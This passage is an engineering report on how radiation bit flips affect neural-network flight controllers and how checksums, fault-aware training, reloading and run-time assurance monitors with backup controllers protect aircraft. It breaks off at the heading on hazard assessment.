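A neural network probably tolerates bit flips better than ordinary control code, in which one wrong bit in an instruction or a memory address can crash the program. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the results, so a small change in one of 64 terms barely moves the total. Many weights are also close to zero. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) suggests that this redundancy could let engineers use less of the extra hardware that protects chips from radiation.

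However, a single corrupted weight can affect the network's output more than all the others. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 fraction bits. The table shows how flipping one bit changes a weight of 0.5.

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
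| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, in effect zero |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most trained weights. Flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous, and about one flip in 32 does this. If the original weight was 1 or more in size, the result is infinity or "not a number", a code for an undefined value.

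How far the damage spreads depends on the network's design. Some networks limit each neuron's output to between −1 and 1, so a corrupted neuron sticks at one end of that range and the others may partly compensate. Many others use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A huge positive value therefore passes to the next layer and may push the final command to the actuator's limit.

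Weights stored as 8-bit integers avoid such extremes. If each step is worth 1/128, the computer stores 0.5 as 64. A single flip can change this by at most 128 steps, to −64, which makes the weight −0.5. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, injected flips into six 8-bit networks that predict numerical values, as a flight controller does. The top bit accounted for 55.5 per cent of the damage from single flips, the next bit for 31.6 per cent, and the other six bits together for 12.8 per cent.

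However, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which attackers needed to flip only one well-chosen bit, on average, to defeat a network with integer weights. Particles strike at random, so they will usually miss that bit, but they can hit it.

A flipped bit probably disrupts a neural network less than it disrupts ordinary code. But a network has far more bits that can flip, and a wrong weight is harder to notice than a crash.

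### How many harmful flips a network can have

If a network occupies M gigabytes and the upset rate is λ per gigabyte-hour, it will have λM upsets an hour on average. To keep dangerous failures below a limit of P per hour, the share of upsets that are dangerous, after any correction, must be no more than

P/(λM)

For a catastrophic failure, P is one in a billion. The table applies this to a small control policy with 5,000 weights (20 kilobytes) and a vision network with 100 million weights (400 megabytes). Both use 32-bit weights and have no protection. Dyer and colleagues estimated the storm rates.

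| Conditions | Upsets per gigabyte-hour | Small policy: upsets an hour | Small policy: share that may be dangerous | Vision network: upsets an hour | Vision network: share that may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | 6 | 0.00012 | 1 in 120,000 | 2.4 | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| Peak of November 2025 | 60 | 0.0012 | 1 in 1.2 million | 24 | 1 in 24 billion |
| Storm like February 1956 | 4,176 | 0.084 | 1 in 84 million | 1,670 | 1 in 1.7 trillion |

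On an ordinary day, all but one in every 120,000 upsets in the small policy must therefore be harmless or corrected. The requirement is much looser for a less critical function. If the vision network only advises a pilot, and wrong advice is a minor failure with a limit of one per 1,000 hours, then up to one upset in 2,400 can cause wrong advice without exceeding the limit.

At the ordinary rate, a given bit flips about 7.5 times in 10 billion hours, so the limit of one in a billion allows only one dangerous bit, whatever the network's size. Even the small policy has 5,000 highest exponent bits, and one of these would flip about every 270,000 hours. An unprotected network with sole control of an airliner could meet the limit only if almost all of those flips were harmless.

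The limit applies to an average over all flight hours, which depends more on ordinary days than on storms. Two hours at 4,176 upsets per gigabyte-hour every 60 years would raise the long-term average of 6 by less than 0.3 per cent. But the average does not show how much the risk rises during the storm.

Ma and Bloom use a much lower rate for flight at 12 kilometres, equivalent to about 0.3 upsets per gigabyte-hour, and conclude that aircraft do not need the new protection they propose. The most sensitive network for which they publish a figure predicts when boiling water stops cooling a surface effectively. It became 5 per cent less accurate after about 340 of its 538,056 bits had flipped. A network that predicts the remaining life of jet engines tolerated about 13,000 flips. By that standard, an aircraft's upset rate is negligible. However, these figures are medians over 400 random patterns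 of damage, and a median would not show a one-in-a-million pattern that causes a crash. Even at their lower rate, a network could have only 25 dangerous bits and still meet the catastrophic limit.

### How long an error lasts

A bit flip in a weight affects every command until the computer reloads that weight. An activation, the intermediate value that one neuron passes to the next, lasts only until the next calculation. At 100 commands a second, a bit flip in an activation corrupts one command, which lasts 10 milliseconds, if the network keeps no state between calculations. An actuator with a top speed of 40 degrees a second can move at most 0.4 degrees in that time.

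In an early study, *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to cross a simulated grid without falling into traps, and repeated each fault experiment 1,000 times. Errors that stayed in memory for the whole journey did much more harm than errors that affected a single decision, which had a negligible effect on success because later decisions could make up for them.

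A recurrent network's internal state lies between these two cases. If a value in that state follows the rule hₜ = 0.98hₜ₋₁ + 0.02d, as in the earlier restart example, and a bit flip changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸, the error shrinks by 2 per cent a step and takes about 4,600 steps, or 46 seconds, to fall below 0.01. Limiting the state to between −1 and 1 would shorten this to just over two seconds. A "not a number" value would persist, because any sum that includes it is also "not a number".

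Giral and colleagues' transformer would use a corrupted reading for up to six seconds. Researchers have begun to irradiate networks that carry information from one moment to the next. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a neutron test of a spiking network, whose neurons accumulate signals over time. The researchers could read the chip's entire internal state, and they triplicated the control circuits to keep communication working during irradiation.

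### Learned drone navigation with corrupted weights

Wan and colleagues also flew a simulated drone through indoor spaces. The policy chose among 25 actions using images from a forward-facing camera, and the researchers measured how far the drone flew before it hit something. They ran each case 100 times.

Bit flips in the weights shortened the flights more than flips in the activations, and flips in the camera image had little effect. This type of network applies the same weight across the whole image, so one wrong weight produces many wrong values. The second fully connected layer, which directly determined the drone's action, was the most vulnerable. Early layers were more tolerant because they discard many values before passing the rest on.

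The number format also affected robustness. The highest bit below the sign was worth 512 in one 16-bit format and 8 in another. Both could represent the trained weights, but the policy was more robust with the second format because bit flips caused smaller errors. Designers can therefore reduce the damage without using more memory by choosing a range no wider than the weights need.

In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) trained a drone policy to tolerate bit errors so that its chip could run at a very low voltage, which saves energy but makes some memory cells unreliable. The simulated drone had to reach a destination without colliding with anything. The researchers tested 500 error patterns in each case.

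| Share of bits in error | Successful flights, ordinary training | Successful flights, training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The improvement is large, but radiation would not produce so many errors. The policy takes 1.1 megabytes, so even a 0.01 per cent error rate means about 880 wrong bits. At 4,176 upsets per gigabyte-hour, that many errors would take about 190 hours to accumulate.

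The same row allows a rough estimate for radiation. If every flip acts independently, a fall from 88.4 to 84.0 per cent means that about one flip in 17,000 turned a successful flight into a failed one. At the ordinary rate of six upsets per gigabyte-hour, the policy trained normally would fail about once in 2.6 million hours, a rate nearly 400 times the catastrophic limit. The estimate could be far off, because chance could explain much of a 4.4-point difference between two groups of 500, and the researchers also injected errors into activations. A failed delivery by a 27-gram drone is also very different from the loss of an airliner. Still, the estimate suggests that a network's natural tolerance can be useful but is far from enough for the most critical functions.

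Random trials are a poor way to find a few dangerous bits among millions, but engineers can test every bit in a small policy. A policy with 5,000 weights has 160,000 bits, and if each simulated flight takes one second of computing, engineers can flip each bit in turn in under two days. The same search would take about 100 years for the vision network. *TreeFI* (2026) makes sampling more efficient by taking the stored values into account. To estimate the failure rate of a small image network, it needed 79,426 injections and an hour and a half, while an established method needed 753,050 injections and more than 14 hours.

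Testing each bit in only one flight is not enough, because a flip that has no effect in cruise may matter in a steep turn. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) searches for both the critical bits and the critical moments in a driving simulator, where the car's movement changes the next camera images. It flips two bits at a time because common error-correcting memory cannot repair a double flip. Such a search finds harmful cases efficiently, but it does not measure how often they would occur by chance.

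### What particle beams reveal

Most of these experiments assume that a particle changes one or two stored bits. Real strikes can also hit the circuits that schedule and carry out calculations, and a single error there can spread to many results.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed graphics processors running image-recognition networks to neutrons. The exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years on the ground. Crashes were more common than silent errors. The researchers called a silent error critical if it changed what the network recognised in the image.

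Error-correcting memory reduced silent errors by 14 to 22 per cent in three of the networks, but most of the errors it removed had been harmless. In one object detector, the share of silent errors that were critical rose from 8 to 61 per cent. Together, these figures would mean that critical errors became more frequent, which is hard to explain. The researchers' safer conclusion is that error correction did not reduce critical errors. It protects data in memory, but the worst errors came from unprotected circuits.

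The team then tried to reproduce the beam results in software. Flipping single bits in another detector's 32-bit calculations understated the critical errors by a factor of 8.66. A mixture that also replaced whole values, or corrupted 32 parallel calculations at once, came very close to the beam results. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports this with more than three million hours of simulator time on a graphics processor's logic gates. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors in those simulations. An estimate based only on flipped weights, such as the one for the drone policy above, may therefore be too optimistic if the network runs on a chip of this kind.

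Some errors also persist across many inputs. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an unprotected accelerator classified a repeating set of ten images in a proton beam. In one event, the accelerator ran at normal speed but gave the same answer for 39 inputs in a row, and that answer was wrong for all ten images. In a flight controller that issues 100 commands a second, an equivalent fault would last 0.39 seconds.

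All nine disruptions in that test began under a wide beam that also covered the external memory and other parts of the board, and none under a narrow beam centred on the main chip. Engineers who protect only the accelerator may therefore leave the parts that fail unprotected. Inside the chip, designers can still harden the most influential registers first. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated flips in an accelerator's registers to find out which groups most affected the result.

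These experiments used networks that interpret images. A small flight policy running on an ordinary processor has far less hardware exposed. But its output is a continuous command, so an error too small to change an image label could still move a control surface.

### Limits on values, and integer weights

The simplest defence specific to networks is to correct values that fall outside the expected range. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) records each layer's activation range on sample data, then forces later values to stay within it. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also considers replacing out-of-range values with zero.

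In a 2021 study, Wan and colleagues applied a similar check to stored weights, with a margin of 10 per cent. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.8, the limit is 0.88, so the computer skips any calculation that uses a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸. The check increased the simulated drone's flight distance by 39 per cent and added less than 3 per cent to the running time.

A range check cannot detect an error that stays within the range, such as a change from 0.5 to −0.5. It therefore does little for 8-bit weights, which stay within their range even when corrupted. Ma and Bloom found that limits on activations had almost no effect on their six networks. A "not a number" value can also get through a range check. A rule such as "if the value is above 10, set it to 10" leaves this value unchanged because the comparison is always false, so the software has to check for it separately.

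Limits on activations can also alter a flight controller's correct commands. When the aircraft is damaged, the network may produce valid activations outside the range recorded in normal flight. Designers should include data from damaged aircraft and unusual flight when they record the range.

Storing the weights as integers prevents the huge values. It also takes a quarter of the memory, so the weights are hit by a quarter as many upsets. It usually reduces accuracy slightly. The network still needs a few floating-point scale factors to convert the integers back into real values, and a bit flip in one of those can corrupt a whole row of weights. Ma and Bloom assumed that these factors were protected.

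### Training with bit errors

In Wan and colleagues' 2023 method, each training step calculates two corrections to the policy, one using the unaltered weights and one using a copy with random bit flips, and applies both. This roughly doubles the calculation in each training step but adds none in flight. When there were no memory errors, the policy flew as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

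Such training spreads the work among many weights, so fewer are critical. It does not detect or repair a flip, and random training examples may never include flips in the few bits where they do the most damage. The researchers also let a drone learn on its own faulty chip, which raised the success rate at one very low voltage from 63.8 to 84.8 per cent. This works because low voltage affects the same memory cells every time, whereas particles strike different ones.

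Ma and Bloom train the network so that a computer can repair it in flight. Each row of weights has to follow a smooth pattern made from up to 32 cosine waves. The computer looks for a weight that departs sharply from the pattern and replaces it with the pattern's value. In one test, this identified 77 per cent of the rows with a flipped top bit, after allowing for false alarms, but only 4 per cent of those with a flip in the next bit. One of the six networks also became 11.8 per cent less accurate before any damage.

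The table gives Ma and Bloom's cost estimates, as multiples of an unprotected 8-bit network that handles one input at a time.

| Protection | Permanent storage | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the hardware | 3 | 3 |
| Error-correcting memory | 1.125 | About 1 |
| Error correction for the top bit only | 1.02 | About 1 |
| Limits on activations | 1 | About 1 |
| Repair from a pattern | 1 | 2.5 |

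In their tests, pattern repair worked better when damage was heavy and many strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. With lighter damage, error-correcting memory left about half of the added error, while pattern repair left about three-quarters. They assumed that a third of strikes flip more than one bit, and when they reduced this to a tenth, error correction kept the networks accurate for longer. The 1996 Saab flight experiment found that only 2 per cent of strikes flipped more than one bit, so ordinary error correction looks like the better choice for an aircraft.

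Triplicating the hardware can greatly reduce how far a small drone can fly, because the extra copies add weight and use power. *FRL-FI* (2022) calculates that, compared with checking for out-of-range values, triplication would shorten the safe flight distance of a DJI Spark by 87.8 per cent, but that of a larger simulated drone by only 9.3 per cent.

### Checksums on the calculations

A checksum can reveal an error in the arithmetic as well as in memory. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with weights (2, 1) and (0, 3), and its inputs are 4 and 5. The outputs are 13 and 15, which add up to 28. Before the flight, the designers add the two weights for each input, which gives 2 and 4. In flight, the computer multiplies these sums by the inputs and gets the same total, 2 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 28. If a bit flip turns the 13 into 141, the outputs add up to 156 and the check fails.

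For a layer with 64 neurons, the column-sum check increases the number of multiplications by about 1.6 per cent. It also detects a flipped weight, because the stored column sums were computed from the original weights. It misses errors that cancel each other out, wrong inputs and faults outside the multiplication, such as in ReLU. The check must allow for rounding in floating-point numbers, so small errors can pass. A flip in the stored column sums causes a false alarm.

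With more than one checksum, a computer can also work out which result is wrong and correct it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) injected faults into 8-bit matrix products on a graphics processor. In 60 trials, the method repaired the result exactly in 59 and recalculated it in the other. It made no undetected wrong repairs, but with so few trials their true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

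*ESupNNet* (2026) instead adds a second network, trained to detect when errors in the first network's weights have caused a wrong classification. The second network can ignore errors that don't affect the result, but it needs memory and computing time, may itself suffer upsets, and gives no exact guarantee of detection.

### Reloading the weights

A frozen network's weights should not change during flight, so the computer can compare a checksum of its working copy with one recorded before the flight and reload the weights if the checksums differ. At 100 megabytes a second, checking the small policy takes 0.2 milliseconds, so the computer can do it in every 10-millisecond control cycle. Checking the vision network takes four seconds, or 400 cycles, so it has to run in the background.

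Reloading the weights from a master copy does not undo commands already sent or correct errors in activations or a recurrent network's internal state. The master copy needs its own protection, because each reload would copy any bit flips there into the network.

These limits cause little trouble for a small frozen policy. Three copies take only 60 kilobytes, and the computer can check them before every command. An adaptive network is much harder to protect because its correct weights keep changing. A checksum computed before the flight no longer applies, and reloading the original weights erases what the controller has learned about a damaged aircraft. The computer can save recent weights and restore them after an error, but it first has to distinguish a flipped bit from a large, legitimate adjustment.

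## Backup controllers and monitors that can overrule the learned one

Checksums and range checks test for faults inside a network. Run-time assurance instead uses an external monitor to check each of the network's commands and block any that would endanger the aircraft, whatever the cause. It combines this monitor with a backup controller. Engineers verify both by conventional methods, so the safety of the aircraft depends less on verifying the network.

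The idea of a backup that can overrule the main controller predates learned flight control. *GURU* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. On US Air Force F-16s, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in May 2016, it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

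### The recoverable set

A simple version repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict its state after that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft from the predicted state.
4. If it could, the proposed command goes to the actuators. If not, the backup's command goes instead.

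The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. It excludes some states that are within those limits now. For example, an aircraft 30 metres above the ground may be sinking too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set before flight and store it as a formula. This may be impractical for a complicated aircraft, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does. The simulated manoeuvre must end in a state the aircraft can maintain, such as a safe circling path. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

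### A worked example with altitude

Suppose an aircraft is at height z above the ground and sinking at v metres per second. The backup can accelerate it upwards at a, after a delay of τ seconds for detection, switching and actuator movement. The aircraft loses vτ of height during the delay and v²/(2a) while the backup stops the descent. It is therefore recoverable if

z ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a = 5 metres per second squared and τ = 0.5 seconds, it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The table shows how this changes with a longer delay or a weaker backup.

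| Sink rate | Height needed: a = 5, τ = 0.5 | With a delay of 1 second | With half the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 60 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 120 m | 195 m |

The formula assumes a constant sink rate during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating the aircraft downwards at 5 metres per second squared, the 50 metres becomes 61. Measurement errors also require a margin. If the altimeter may read 5 metres too high and the measured sink rate may be 2 metres per second too low, the 50 metres becomes 64.

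### Switching to the backup or adjusting the command

Switching is simple but can be abrupt. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is recoverable, the policy may immediately descend again and trigger another switch. This rapid alternation, called chatter, can wear out actuators. Auto GCAS avoids it by holding its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

A filter can instead change the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires. It uses a barrier function, S, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. Ignoring the delay, the altitude example has

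S = z − v²/(2a)

The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dS/dt ≥ −κS

where κ is a positive constant. The margin S may shrink, but the permitted rate falls to zero at the edge, so the aircraft cannot cross it. For the general aircraft model ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is

∇S(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κS(x)

where ∇S is the gradient of S, which describes how S changes with each part of the state. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's.

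In the altitude example, u is the upward acceleration, and the condition for a sinking aircraft becomes

u ≥ a(1 − κS/v)

With κ = 0.5 per second, a = 5 and a sink rate of 20 metres per second:

- At 100 metres, u must be at least −2.5, so the policy may still steepen the descent a little.
- At 60 metres, u must be at least 2.5. The filter raises a command of 0 to 2.5 but leaves a command of 3 unchanged.
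- At 40 metres, the aircraft needs the full 5.

The filter works only if the actuators can deliver the required command. If a fault has halved the available acceleration, no command satisfies the condition at 40 metres. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases.

A filter also leaves a faulty policy in control. A network with corrupted weights could keep pushing the aircraft towards the same limit until its battery is empty. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by combining a filter that corrects individual commands with a switch that hands control to the verified controller if the assumptions behind the learned one no longer hold.

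### Four premises

The claim that the aircraft stays recoverable whatever the learned controller commands depends on four premises:

- The monitor's inputs are correct.
- The monitor acts in time.
- The backup can recover the aircraft from every state that the monitor permits.
- A failure that disables the learned controller leaves the monitor and backup working.

Brat and Pai (2023) recommend all four in the NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. Setting the argument out this way shows where a fault could break it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) also uses premise-based arguments to identify risks in a system at the highest assurance level.

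### If a sensor freezes

Suppose the altimeter freezes at 120 metres while the aircraft sinks at 20 metres per second. The aircraft passes 50 metres after 3.5 seconds and hits the ground after 6, but the monitor still receives 120 and never switches to the backup. This violates the premise that the monitor's inputs are correct. If the learned controller and the backup use the same altimeter, it also violates the premise that they are independent.

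A residual test could detect the fault, because the altitude should be falling by 20 metres a second. But if the discrepancy must last a second before the monitor acts, as with a faulty probe on the A330, the aircraft needs 70 metres instead of 50. The backup should also use as few sensors as possible. For example, it could stop the descent by holding a set pitch attitude and thrust, without using the altimeter.

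The drone in *Aero-VPA* (2026) has a monitor that runs 100 times a second and looks 0.4 seconds ahead, which covers the drone's 0.24-second response delay. The monitor relies on a depth camera and an estimate of the drone's position and velocity, so a frozen camera image could hide a new obstacle even though the timing is adequate.

Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a system that supports it has failed, because false attitude data might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This restriction is sensible with a pilot on board, but on an uncrewed aircraft it would leave the learned controller unsupervised. A better response there is to switch early to a backup that can fly with the remaining sensors.

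### If a power bus fails

If the monitor and backup share a power bus with the learned controller, a bus failure will stop all three, so the monitor and backup need the separate supplies described earlier. The switch also has to work when the monitor has failed. The monitor can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the switch can select the backup if the signal stops.

The backup controller should run throughout the flight. If it takes two seconds to start, an aircraft sinking at 20 metres per second loses another 40 metres of altitude. When a bus fails, the sensors on it stop reporting, and the monitor must treat their readings as missing instead of reusing the last values.

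The same bus may power some of the actuators. If losing the bus halves the available acceleration, the aircraft needs 90 metres to recover. A monitor set for full acceleration will switch to the backup controller at 50 metres, and the aircraft will hit the ground at about 14 metres per second. Designers can set the monitor for the weaker acceleration at all times, but this restricts the learned controller even when nothing is wrong. Alternatively, the monitor can use an estimate of actuator effectiveness, but a wrong estimate can make it switch too late.

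### If memory is corrupted

Run-time assurance works well against a bit flip in the learned controller's weights, because the monitor only has to detect a dangerous command. However, a "not a number" output can fail to trigger the rule "switch if the height is too low", just as it can pass a range check. Hobbs and colleagues instead accept the learned command only if the predicted state is inside the safe set. An undefined value fails this test, so the backup takes over.

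A bit flip in the monitor's memory is more dangerous. If the monitor stores the available acceleration as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest exponent bit changes 2.5 to 5. At a sink rate of 20 metres per second, the monitor then calculates a required height of 50 metres instead of 90. The monitor has few such constants, so keeping three copies of each takes little memory. If the flip stops the monitor, the missing heartbeat triggers the backup.

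Memory errors in the backup can stay hidden because its commands normally go unused. If the backup fails silently once every 10,000 hours on average, and the aircraft tests it only before each ten-hour flight, the average chance that it has failed when needed is about 1 in 2,000. Testing it every minute reduces this to about 1 in 1.2 million.

Separate memory protects the backup from an upset in the learned controller's computer, but not from a design flaw they share. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear control systems, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. A backup with hand-written control laws differs greatly from a neural network, but both may still depend on the same sensors or specification.

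Suppose the learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail once in a million demands. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command goes uncorrected once in a billion hours, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure. If 1 per cent of the events that cause dangerous commands also disable the monitor or backup, the rate rises to about once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the limit.

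### Flight tests and the industry standard

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which Collins Aerospace and Boeing put a neural network under supervision. The network planned how a test aircraft should avoid another aircraft, and a conventional planner produced an alternative plan. Run-time assurance software predicted the test aircraft's path under each plan, compared both paths with the other aircraft's predicted path and selected a plan. The scenarios included a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. The presentation gives no success rates. Cofer also reports that formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could catch such an error even if testing had missed it.

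*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in which a barrier-function filter on the VISTA F-16 kept a human pilot within limits on g, altitude and position. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests on small drones in which safety software ran independently of the unassured autopilot, assessed risk in flight and could start emergency actions automatically or through the pilot.

These tests show that monitors and backups can work on real aircraft. They are weaker evidence that the same protections would work with a learned inner loop, which may issue rapid or strange commands that no pilot would. The tests also focused on unsafe commands and hazards outside the aircraft, so they provide little evidence of how a monitor behaves after losing its own sensors or power. The safety filter in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, which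 limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move, has not yet run on embedded flight hardware.

In June 2026, the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*. The project assessed run-time assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce the risk of learned systems, and the report recommends further research on real-time monitoring.

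The main industry standard is ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards. Hobbs and colleagues note that the second edition also allows for designs that filter commands instead of switching to a backup controller.

The standard presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers have not assured in the usual way. Brat and Pai disagree in part, arguing that developers should still have to assure the learned controller because it may interact with the monitor and backup in unexpected ways. The standard itself warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. The faults above support Brat and Pai's caution, because a network that rarely issues dangerous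 commands also rarely depends on all four premises at once.

### Needless switching

A cautious monitor may interrupt safe flight so often that people stop using it. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its developers accordingly ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions.

They also had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when the pilots felt it was necessary. From these flights they concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft sinking at 20 metres per second descends 30 metres in that time, so the monitor in the altitude example can switch anywhere from 50 to 80 metres. Switching at 64 metres to allow for measurement errors is acceptable, but switching at 90 metres in case an actuator has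 failed is too early for a healthy aircraft. Better fault diagnosis would therefore reduce needless switching as well as late switching.

### When the backup is the weaker controller

A more serious objection is that the backup may be unable to fly the damaged aircraft. If the learned controller is compensating for a jammed rudder and briefly exceeds a limit, the monitor may hand control to simple control laws designed for an undamaged aircraft.

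Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found a version of this problem in a simulated spacecraft. A small language model interprets orders, other software checks its plans, and a learned controller adapts to actuator faults. A shield enforces nine formal rules, and Shojaei used a model checker to verify that the shield's predictions were sound.

For faults within the range covered in training, the learned controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of those that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller with no knowledge of the fault recovered from none. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 per cent of the changes in strength. A shield that switched permanently to a safe mode could therefore stop a capable controller from completing its recovery.

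Shojaei gave the learned controller a deadline to recover before the shield intervened. The learned controller stayed in control 94.5 per cent of the time, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover. Shojaei set the deadline with a split-conformal method, which uses recorded examples to choose a limit. With 99 recorded recoveries, the 95th shortest recovery time should be long enough for at least 95 per cent of new recoveries, if they resemble the recorded ones. This condition matters because even a retrained controller recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent of faults outside the training range.

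A spacecraft far from any obstacle can often wait, but an aircraft near the ground may have only a second or two. For an aircraft, the deadline would have to expire while the backup can still recover it.

Designers could also use a more capable backup. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup can be unverified, even a neural network, if a monitor checks each recovery path the backup proposes and stores the last safe one. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the stored one. After damage, however, the monitor needs a model of the damaged aircraft to judge whether a path is safe.

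### The handover itself

If the learned controller has the elevator 8 degrees up and the backup starts at zero, the surface moves suddenly when the backup takes over. The backup should therefore follow the actual actuator positions while it is inactive, and start from those positions when it takes over.

Fading the backup in is gentler than switching abruptly, but the aircraft loses more height. In the altitude example, building up to full acceleration over half a second adds about 5 metres to the loss at a sink rate of 20 metres per second. Returning control to the learned controller needs similar care, because a recurrent network's internal state may no longer match the aircraft's situation. Alternating between two controllers can make an aircraft unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so Brat and Pai recommend showing that the switching is stable. Engineers can test this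 by forcing handovers in both directions during turns, climbs and simulated failures, as well as in level flight.

### Hold, divert, land or end the flight

The backup can return control to the learned controller after a brief fault, but it has to finish the flight after a lasting failure. An uncrewed aircraft may have no link to a person who could take over, so designers choose the final actions in advance.

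| Action | What the aircraft needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stable control, and position to stay over one place | Uses energy without reaching safety |
| Divert | Navigation and enough energy for the route | May take the aircraft over people |
| Land | Precise control of height and speed, and a clear site | Leaves little room for error |
| End the flight | A parachute, or enough control to reach an empty area | Probably damages or destroys the aircraft |

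A multirotor can hold by hovering, while an aeroplane has to circle. At 20 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, its circle has a radius of about 70 metres. Without a position measurement, the aeroplane drifts with the wind, and a wind of 5 metres per second carries it 3 kilometres in ten minutes.

Holding gives the operator time to restore a link or wait for a runway, but it needs a time limit. A drone that has 30 minutes of energy, is 12 minutes from its landing site and must keep 5 minutes in reserve can hold for at most 13 minutes. The MQ-9 lost in December 2014 circled near its landing site until its batteries were too weak to lower the landing gear safely.

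The backup may also have to choose which limit to break. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not pass. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first will avoid the ground but may cross the boundary. If people are on the other side, designers may prefer a system that considers both limits together, although it is more expensive to develop.

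Ending a flight by parachute can still cause harm. A drone descending at 5 metres per second from 120 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second lands about 190 metres downwind. The release needs its own power supply and should work without the flight computer. A false signal would bring down a healthy aircraft, so designers may require two separate signals. This makes accidental release less likely but adds another way for the parachute to fail when the aircraft needs it.

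## How failures are tested before an aircraft is approved

Monitors and backup controllers are useful only if they work after something else has failed, and a manufacturer must show that they do before the aircraft enters service. Engineers start with analysis on paper, then run tests with more and more of the real equipment.

Suppose an uncrewed fly-by-wire aircraft has three air-data units, a learned inner loop and a simple backup controller that can fly without airspeed. It stalls at 60 metres per second in level flight, and at 71 metres per second in a turn with 45 degrees of bank, because the wings have to produce 41 per cent more lift. One air-data unit stops working while the aircraft is in such a turn at 80 metres per second.

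### From hazard assessment to flight test

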